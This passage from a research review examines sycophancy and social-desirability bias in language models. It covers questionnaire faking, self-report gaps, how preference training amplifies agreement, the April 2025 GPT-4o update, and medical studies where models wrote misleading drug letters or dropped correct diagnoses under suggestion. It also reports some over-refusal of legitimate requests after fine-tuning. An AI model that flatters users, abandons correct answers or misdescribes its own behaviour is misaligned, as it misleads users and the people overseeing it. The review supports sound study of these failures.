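The model indicates on a seven-point scale which of two statements describes it better, and by how much. Adding up the choices would not give usable scores, because every point for one trait takes a point from another, so all respondents end up with the same total. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement has a hidden appeal that depends on the respondent's traits, and the answer reflects the difference in appeal between the two statements.

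The pairs were part of the experiment, described earlier, in which nine models answered first honestly and then to make a good impression. Each of the 50 characters that a model played had an assigned personality and answered the 60 statements both singly and in pairs. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the good-impression score and calculated

effect size = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

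over the 50 characters, reversing the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more desirable profile. If the characters moved by 0.9 on average and the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.6, the effect size would be 1.5.

The shift toward the desirable end was significant in all 45 comparisons with single statements, but in only four of 45 with pairs. The other 41 shifts may not have been zero, because with only 50 characters and a correction for the number of tests, a shift has to reach an effect size of about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues note that some models still shifted enough to be a concern.

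The pairs were also somewhat worse at recovering the personalities that the researchers had assigned. For most models, the correlation between assigned and estimated traits stayed above 0.5, which the researchers regard as acceptable, but it was often higher with single statements. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60, and some probably comes from the paired format itself. If a character becomes kinder, calmer and more diligent all at once, both statements in a pair gain appeal and the choice between them hardly changes. This cancels out faking, but it also makes the pairs poor at detecting a character who really is better than average on every trait.

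Because the models were told to fake, the effect sizes do not show how much they fake without being told to. A model whose supposedly honest answers were already flattering would have little room to improve them, so its effect size would be misleadingly small. Okada and colleagues suggest using their measure in situations where nobody mentions making an impression, but did not do so themselves. It is therefore unknown whether matched pairs would reduce the shift that Salecha and colleagues found when a model merely recognised the questionnaire.

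Asking a model to choose between paired statements does not remove response bias either, since the model can favour the left-hand statement as easily as it can favour "agree". The bias was larger in Meyer and colleagues' risk-taking tasks, where the respondent often chooses between labelled options, than on the personality questionnaire.

### Rewording the questions in simulated surveys

Nobody knows a language model's true agreeableness, so it is hard to say whether a less flattering score is a more accurate one. Simulated opinion surveys are easier to judge, because researchers can compare the models' answers with those of real respondents. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, used ten questions from a 2020 American election survey. They created 5,441 imaginary respondents, as many as in the human sample, by drawing attributes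 such as age, race and party from the survey's figures. Two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1 mini then answered for them.

The researchers marked a desirable answer for nine of the questions, such as "increase" for the question on whether the government should spend more to help people pay for health insurance. They then calculated how much further the models leaned toward the desirable answers than people did, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. The average gap was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

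Four changes to the prompt were meant to bring the models' answers closer to the human ones. The most successful asked what "this respondent" would think, instead of "you", and toned down loaded words. It narrowed the average absolute gap from 0.31 to 0.25 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1 mini, but slightly widened it for the larger Llama model. With so few questions, only the smaller Llama model's improvement was clear enough to expect on other questions. The third-person wording alone reliably improved the answers of both the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1 mini.

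Surveys of people on sensitive subjects routinely promise not to judge the respondent. With GPT-4.1 mini, a paragraph asking for sincerity and saying that no answer was correct or desirable widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.26, possibly because such a paragraph reveals that the question is sensitive. Popa and colleagues used a similar promise as the baseline in their experiment on faking, so their baseline may not have been neutral. Instructing GPT-4.1 mini to reason logically also widened the gap. Reversing the questions gave unstable results, partly because a reversed question about gender roles no longer had quite the same meaning.

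The gap is an imperfect measure of social desirability because the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions. A model with left-leaning opinions would look much the same as a model that gives respectable answers. The third-person wording may also work for a reason unrelated to approval. With the third-person wording, models predict what a particular respondent would think, and they may be better at that than at playing the person.

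### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

A questionnaire is usually useful to developers and regulators only if the answers predict how a model will behave. Human personality tests are a weak basis for judging this, because their items are about parties and chores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five stable traits, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

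The same models then replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and its ratings was 0.09. The ratings were noisy, but not enough to explain this, since accurate self-descriptions could still have produced correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Raters agreed most about which models were guarded, yet the correlation between their ratings and self-described guardedness was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but raters found it much more guarded than average.

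Verbosity did better, at 0.40, although with 25 models even that could be due to chance. It had little to do with how many words a model wrote. Contreras suggests that caution carries more moral weight in training than verbosity, so models learn to describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are. If so, self-descriptions would be least informative on the traits that people most approve of. The evidence for this is thin because it compares only two traits.

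Using other language models as raters can hide the problem. For responsiveness, roughly the quality of being a good assistant, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against AI raters would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

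Self-descriptions can predict behaviour under narrower conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. They instead asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, and then gave them the task. One task measured sycophancy and was modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with sycophantic behaviour, as high as the usual correlation between people's intentions and actions, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing.

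When the task was in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell to −0.07. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly similar across conversations but their behaviour did not, which suggests that having their earlier answers in view had influenced what they did. In a task about expressing confidence honestly, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, remained consistent across conversations overall. Users normally meet a model in a fresh conversation, where it has not just answered questions about whether it gives in to pressure, so its answers to such questions are weak evidence of whether it will correct a user.

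## Why training rewards answers that people like

Whether a chatbot corrects a user depends partly on which answers earned high scores during its training. Many researchers trace sycophancy to preference training. The mathematics of this training shows how raters' fairly mild preference for answers that agree with the user can make a model agree most of the time.

### From comparisons to a reward

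The raters who choose between pairs of answers often have little guidance on what "better" means. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* quotes Anthropic researchers who let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It also cites experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Developers need to turn these choices into a score for each answer. They usually do so with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

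probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters chose an agreeable answer over an accurate one 73% of the time, the reward model would learn to score the agreeable answer about one point higher, whatever the raters' reasons.

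### How far the reward moves a model

The developers then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. Pursuing reward alone could lead to strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − penalty weight × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then averages over the answers that the new model gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem:

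new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the starting model has only two possible replies. It agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0, and the penalty weight is 0.5. These are invented numbers. The two replies then have these weights:

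agreeing: 0.20 × e^(1 / 0.5) = 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48

correcting: 0.80 × e^0 = 0.80

The model now agrees about 65% of the time, since 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.80) ≈ 0.65. The next table varies the example, again with invented numbers.

| Agreement before training | Raters prefer agreement | Reward lead for agreeing | Penalty weight | Agreement after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 73% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 65% |
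| 20% | 73% of the time | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 73% of the time | 1 | 0.25 | 93% |
| 20% | 55% of the time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 1% | 73% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 20% | 27% of the time | −1 | 0.5 | 3% |

A smaller penalty weight lets the model drift further toward agreement. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. If raters prefer the correction, the same procedure nearly eliminates agreement, so whether preference training produces sycophancy depends on what raters reward.

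Real training only approximates this optimum. Shapira and colleagues show that under light training pressure, sycophancy rises when agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The one heavy loss slightly outweighs the nine narrow wins, so training reduces agreement. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even when the average reward for agreeing is lower.

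### What raters and reward models preferred

An early study of commercial chatbots looked at both their behaviour and the preferences behind it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all of which their developers have since replaced. All five were sycophantic on four tasks:

- Asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, they were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
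- Told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- A hesitant wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.
- When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To see what raters had rewarded, the researchers had GPT-4 label the answers in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. But the raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

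Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score pairs of replies to 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also tended to prefer the explanation, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The raters had no internet access, so they could not check which reply was right.

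Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in publicly available reward models. For each question in which the user made a false suggestion, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. They then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the reward gap predicted the direction of change in both groups of questions.

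However, people may prefer agreeable answers simply because agreement is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement from correctness by grading whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, but a model could still learn from them to agree regardless of whether the user is right.

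The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues had suggested that sycophancy would be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person shares the misconception in the question. The Chatbot Arena result fits this explanation, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

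Developers now often have a language model grade answers against written criteria, which is much cheaper than using human raters but doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 such values, and on criteria that emphasised the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, and it was higher in the first case for all 20 values. But the researchers had chosen those values because they expected an effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

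### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

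The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that thumbs-up ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In the formula, this would have raised the reward for agreeing with users relative to the reward for correcting them. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

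OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But a user trial measures approval, as the thumbs-up ratings did, so it was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for that. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict and later called that the wrong decision.

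The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar setup in 14 newer and older models by placing a paragraph describing the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else had little effect. Stored information about a user can therefore increase a chatbot's sycophancy without further training.

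### Looking inside the models

A model that agrees with a mistaken user might not know the answer. To rule this out, several groups have looked inside models for a correct answer that the user's opinion displaces. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on multiple-choice exam questions. When the user wrongly said "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose B 63.7% of the time on average.

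A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which answer it would give if it stopped after a particular layer. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the right and wrong answers scored about equally in the early layers. When the prompt contained no opinion, the right answer pulled ahead in the middle and later layers. Adding a user's opinion made the user's answer pull ahead instead, and it was dominant by about layer 19. The word "overridden" is therefore slightly misleading, since the right answer never gained a clear lead in these runs.

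Wang and colleagues next copied the internal activity at one late layer from a neutral run into a run that included the user's opinion. In Llama, this reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap made the model sycophantic on 47% of neutral questions. The activity at that layer clearly affects the answer, but because it is the model's last layer (layer 32), the swap gives little evidence about where the preference arose.

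*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026), by Shiromani and colleagues, compares a model's internal state with the explanation it writes. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They measure how strongly the model's activity points toward the truth when it represents its own answer, then subtract the same measurement taken while it writes its explanation. A large difference suggests that the model had the correct answer available but its explanation supported a different one. Niculescu (2026), in *When the market asks no price*, summarises the finding as suppression of existing knowledge rather than a lack of it. Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on the autoencoder. A general-purpose one may miss relevant features.

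Other researchers locate sycophancy elsewhere. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, could change it most effectively through a few middle-layer attention heads, which move information between words. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traces it to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. These findings may be compatible, because the studies used different tests and methods. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not established whether a user's stated opinion and a bare "are you sure?" influence the model through the same components.

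### Imitation, obedience and reasonable deference

Sycophancy in a finished model doesn't show which stage of training caused it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. During that stage, its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the reward model from that stage to choose among an earlier model's replies, the chosen replies repeated mistakes less often.

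*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families, from base models that had only learned to predict text to the released chatbots. The models answered multiple-choice questions in two situations. In the first, someone's claim about the answer appeared before the question. In the second, the user objected after the model answered.

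A claim placed before the question moved every base model toward the claimed answer. Base models have had no preference training, so it cannot explain this shift, but imitation of human text can, since people often go along with what someone has just said. The base models also gave a professor somewhat more weight than a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. But much of the effect did not depend on deference, since writing "One of the listed options is B" moved the models at least half as far toward B as a professor's endorsement did. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that this kind of agreement does not require preference training. Their seven models included OPT, Falcon and Pythia, which had not had it, and every model followed the user at least 46.6% of the time. These are old models that do poorly on exam questions, so following the user may rarely have meant giving up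 a correct answer.

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned more answers than its base model did. This kind of sycophancy comes from the later stages of training, but not necessarily from raters' preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

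Obedience to instructions could explain the early rise. A model that has learned to do what users ask may treat an objection as a request for a different answer. Noël similarly describes sycophancy as a conflict that instruction training creates between truthfulness and compliance. This explanation is hard to separate completely from preference training, because developers sometimes use an existing chatbot to write the example conversations. If preference training made that chatbot sycophantic, its examples could pass the tendency on to the new model.

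*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the rise in sycophantic agreement in the newer OLMo 3 to the preference stage of training. The developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase. Six methods that also used the rejected answers produced at least as large an increase as the original method. So the contrast between preferred and rejected answers seems to contribute more than imitation of the preferred ones.

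Deferring to a user can also be reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to A on a question with two options, and a user who is right 60% of the time says B. If their errors are independent, the model should still assign A a probability of 86%. If the user is right 95% of the time, that probability should fall to 32%, and the model should change its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models adopt a suggested answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source increases. On this view, models use information from the conversation much as they should, but give the user's position too much weight.

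Two results count against reasonable deference as the whole explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a self-described beginner had almost as much influence as a self-described expert, with differences of at most 4.4 percentage points, perhaps because models use an explicit accuracy figure better than a job title. The second result is more serious. Yao and colleagues found that many models changed their answers regardless of how sure they had been. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the released versions of OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of their firmest answers. A reasonable listener would defend firm answers more than doubtful ones, as Qwen 2.5 did when it gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers but nearly all of its least firm.

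There is therefore good evidence that training is a cause of sycophancy, though how much preference training adds depends on the data and the order of training stages. The evidence that training also causes the shift toward socially desirable answers on recognisable questionnaires is much weaker. Salecha and colleagues and O'Malley suspect it does, but neither study compared the same model before and after preference training. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, but did not test whether recognising the questionnaire changed the scores. Raters also compare replies to users, not a model's ratings of statements like "I keep my promises", so the model would have to apply what it learned from those comparisons to a rather different task.

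### Training against sycophancy

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes one early remedy, a short round of extra training on artificial examples showing that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a statement is true. After this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's opinion up to 10.0% less often on questions without a correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with plainly wrong sums.

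Developers can also change the reward. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model scored, and the replies chosen with this version were less sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the ordinary reward model ranked best out of 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth.

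Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement with false beliefs to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the invented antibiotics example, the deduction would be one point. Agreeing and correcting would then earn the same reward, and the model would still agree 20% of the time after training. The method doesn't remove any of the sycophancy the model had before training. They prove that the method changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy when it was used to choose among several replies.

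*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that removing up to 60,000 bad examples from OLMo 3's training data had little effect on sycophancy, even though the same method reduced other unwanted behaviours. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data instead, so that agreement is not preferred most often in the cases where users need correcting.

Another approach, called steering, adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its training. A single adjustment may not work for every kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement about facts and agreement about opinions have similar internal representations in Gemma 3 but more distinct ones in Llama 3.1.

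All of these remedies could make a model disagree too readily. The deduction that Shapira and colleagues propose applies only when the user is wrong, so developers need a reliable way to tell when that is. Suppose the starting model agreed with a correct user 80% of the time, and a developer mistakenly applied the one-point deduction. If agreeing and disagreeing replies otherwise earned the same reward, agreement would fall to about 35%. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes a more selective approach, which trains a model to resist persuasion when its own answer is right. This training made models less likely to abandon correct answers when questioned.

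Measures of sycophancy can miss this problem. A common one is the flip rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under neutral wording but gets wrong once the user suggests a wrong answer. Yao and colleagues point out that an answer flips only if the user's influence exceeds the model's initial preference for its own answer. Later training made that preference two to twenty times stronger, usually with little change in accuracy. Released models therefore flipped less often than base models when the user's claim came before the question, although the claim influenced them just as much. The stronger preference also makes them less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

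Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure, the rate of inappropriate agreement, has a related gap because it does not count cases where a model wrongly disputes a valid claim. Their grader can recognise these cases, but a model that contradicted everybody would still score perfectly. *FIGS* (2026), a grading scheme for longer conversations, does count it as a fault when a model keeps its position after the user gives good new reasons. Its instructions to graders describe this fault as rare, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about models that developers have trained hard to resist users.

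### What OpenAI asks of its models

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests before release and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the Spec's defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. Truthfulness is harder to override than tone because it takes an explicit instruction. A user could ask ChatGPT to argue, for a debate exercise, that antibiotics cure colds, but ChatGPT should not change its answer just because the user believes they do. OpenAI also says it intends to train for users' benefit,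 not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit them.

The Spec describes target behaviour, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and has published a set of tests to track how far the models differ from it.

OpenAI doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour. It thinks that as systems become more autonomous, trust will depend more on broader skills, such as communicating uncertainty well and keeping track of what the user intends.

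## What happens when people put leading medical questions to a model

Someone who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol in Europe) might ask a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The accurate reply is that they are the same drug. If the chatbot invents reasons instead, the user becomes more confident that they are different drugs and may later take a full dose of each, and too much acetaminophen can destroy the liver.

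Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this question in *When helpfulness backfires* to show how a person can produce false medical information without meaning to. They tested how often models accept such a premise when the models have the information needed to reject it.

### A letter based on a false premise

The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly obscure, each with one brand name and one generic name. Their earlier work had shown that all five models could match the names almost perfectly. They then told each model that the brand-name drug had been found to have new side effects, and asked for a persuasive letter telling people to take the generic version instead. Such a letter makes no sense, because the two are the same drug. Brand and generic pills can differ in their inactive ingredients, but nothing in the request suggested that these caused the side effects.

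The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model refused, first with the plain request and then with two added instructions. One gave the model permission to refuse, and the other told it to recall how the two names are related before answering.

| Model | Plain request | With both instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
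| Llama 3 8B | 3 | at least 33 |

The GPT models wrote every letter requested. Llama 3 70B refused most often but still wrote 29 letters, or 58%. The press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, gives the lowest compliance rate as 42%, but that is the share of requests Llama refused.

The models could recognise the drug names, so ignorance can't explain these letters, and Chen and colleagues therefore call the behaviour sycophancy. But the user had also told the models to write something, so they may have been following instructions more than deferring to the user's apparent belief about the drugs. The results when the models were given permission to refuse support this reading for the larger GPT models. With that permission alone, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, although the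 user's apparent belief hadn't changed. Permission alone made little difference to the Llama models. The letters would mislead anyone who read them, whatever the cause.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to recall the facts has a practical weakness, because somebody has to know in advance which fact the user has got wrong. Even with both instructions, Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without correctly explaining what was wrong with them, so a real user would still have believed that the drugs were different.

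### Training models to refuse

Fine-tuning can train a model to refuse illogical requests without instructions that anticipate the mistake. Chen and colleagues collected 300 answers that larger models had given to the illogical requests when prompted with both instructions, then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to give similar answers without them. Training the Llama model took less than an hour, at an estimated cost of under $10.

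After training, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12 before, and gave the right reason in 79 of them. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30, and gave the right reason in 70, up from none. The improvement carried over to performers, writers and places that have two names, so the models had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

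The trained models might have learned to check whether two names refer to the same thing, or merely to distrust any request for an announcement telling people to switch from one thing to another. To test whether the models would still comply with reasonable requests, the researchers wrote 20, ten of them based on real safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. The trained GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive refusal, partly because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. That conclusion seems generous, since a hospital could hardly use a model that refuses a quarter or more of legitimate announcements, although 20 requests are too few to estimate the rate well. The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed, but tests made up mostly of ordinary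 questions would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

### Suggested diagnoses in dental radiology

Diagnosis is harder than matching drug names, so a model that accepts a wrong suggestion may have been unable to answer correctly without it. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) checked for this by first recording each model's answers without a suggestion. They wrote 200 cases in Turkish about diseases of the mouth and jaw, half of them with an image, and gave them to five chatbots in March 2026.

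Each model received three versions of each case, in separate sessions. The first was neutral. The second added that the finding was thought to be associated with a wrong diagnosis, which two specialists had judged plausible. The third attributed the same diagnosis to a radiologist.

Suppose the patient has an ameloblastoma, a tumour of the jaw, and the user suggests a giant cell granuloma. A model that says ameloblastoma in the neutral version and granuloma after the suggestion has gone from right to wrong, which Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues had earlier called regressive sycophancy in *SycEval*. A model that first says myxoma, which is also wrong, and then changes to granuloma has replaced its own error with the user's. A change to any diagnosis other than the suggested one doesn't count as sycophantic. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the version that cited a radiologist.

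| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, radiologist cited | Right answers given up for the suggestion | Wrong answers followed by the suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5 | 28.5 | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 39.5 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 33.0 | 40.9 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 28.3 | 48.1 |

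When the suggestion of a wrong diagnosis did not cite a radiologist, it overturned between 12% and 28% of right answers. Citing a radiologist roughly tripled the odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy on the neutral questions did not reliably predict resistance to the suggestion. Gemini was the most accurate model on those questions but lost half of its accuracy on the leading ones.

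When a model was already wrong, adopting the user's suggestion does not lower its accuracy, so a test that counts only right answers that became wrong would miss the change. The change can still do harm. A dentist who suspects a granuloma and gets the same answer from a chatbot appears to have an independent second opinion, but the chatbot has only repeated the suspicion.

Some of this deference is reasonable, since the models were right in only 59% of neutral cases and a radiologist would probably do better. But the models' stated confidence was much higher than their accuracy. It averaged 90% in the neutral version, against 59% accuracy, and 77% when the prompt cited a radiologist, against 36% accuracy. In the radiologist version, average confidence was as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so a user could not have used it to spot the errors.

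Geduk and colleagues gave each model each version only once. Models' answers vary from run to run, so some of the changes would have happened without any suggestion. But chance alone would not explain why citing a radiologist made such a difference, because both misleading versions suggested the same diagnosis.

### Anxious patients with brain aneurysms

Patients can also influence a model without stating anything false. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, and one in the brain may burst or may never cause trouble. Surgeons can clip it through an opening in the skull or fill it with coils fed through the blood vessels. Both procedures carry risks, so the choice between treating and watching is often close. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used the cases of 67 patients whose aneurysms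 had not burst. A hospital's specialist team had recommended watching 49 of them and treating 18.

Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro received each case in four versions with the same clinical facts. One was a doctor's summary and another was the patient's account. The other two were the patient's account with an added statement of fear, either of treatment or of leaving the aneurysm alone. The researchers ran each version five times and took the majority answer.

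The three models reacted differently. When the patient feared treatment, Claude switched from recommending treatment to not committing itself in ten cases, and never switched the other way. Gemini reacted more to the patient's voice than to fear. When given the patient's neutral account instead of the doctor's summary, it dropped a recommendation to treat in seven cases and added none, so it no longer recommended treatment more often than the specialists did. ChatGPT recommended treatment more often than the specialists in all four versions. It also switched from clips to coils in seven cases when the patient was speaking, and its recommendations for coils rose from 21 to 28 when the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone.

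Not all of this is sycophancy, because a good doctor also considers a patient's fear of surgery when two options are nearly equal. The specialists' recommendation is a sensible standard but not a proven right answer. Depending on the comparison, between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same. Adding fear moved 18 recommendations away from the specialists' choice and 10 toward it, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. Narayan and colleagues attribute Claude's reluctance to Anthropic training its models on written principles, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

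Gemini's wording is more worrying than its recommendations. When the patient feared a rupture, 85% of its replies opened with empathy, and these replies used confident phrases more often than any other model's replies did in either fearful version. A frightened patient might find such a reply persuasive whether or not its recommendation was good, and counting changed recommendations would not reveal this.

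### Several turns of pressure

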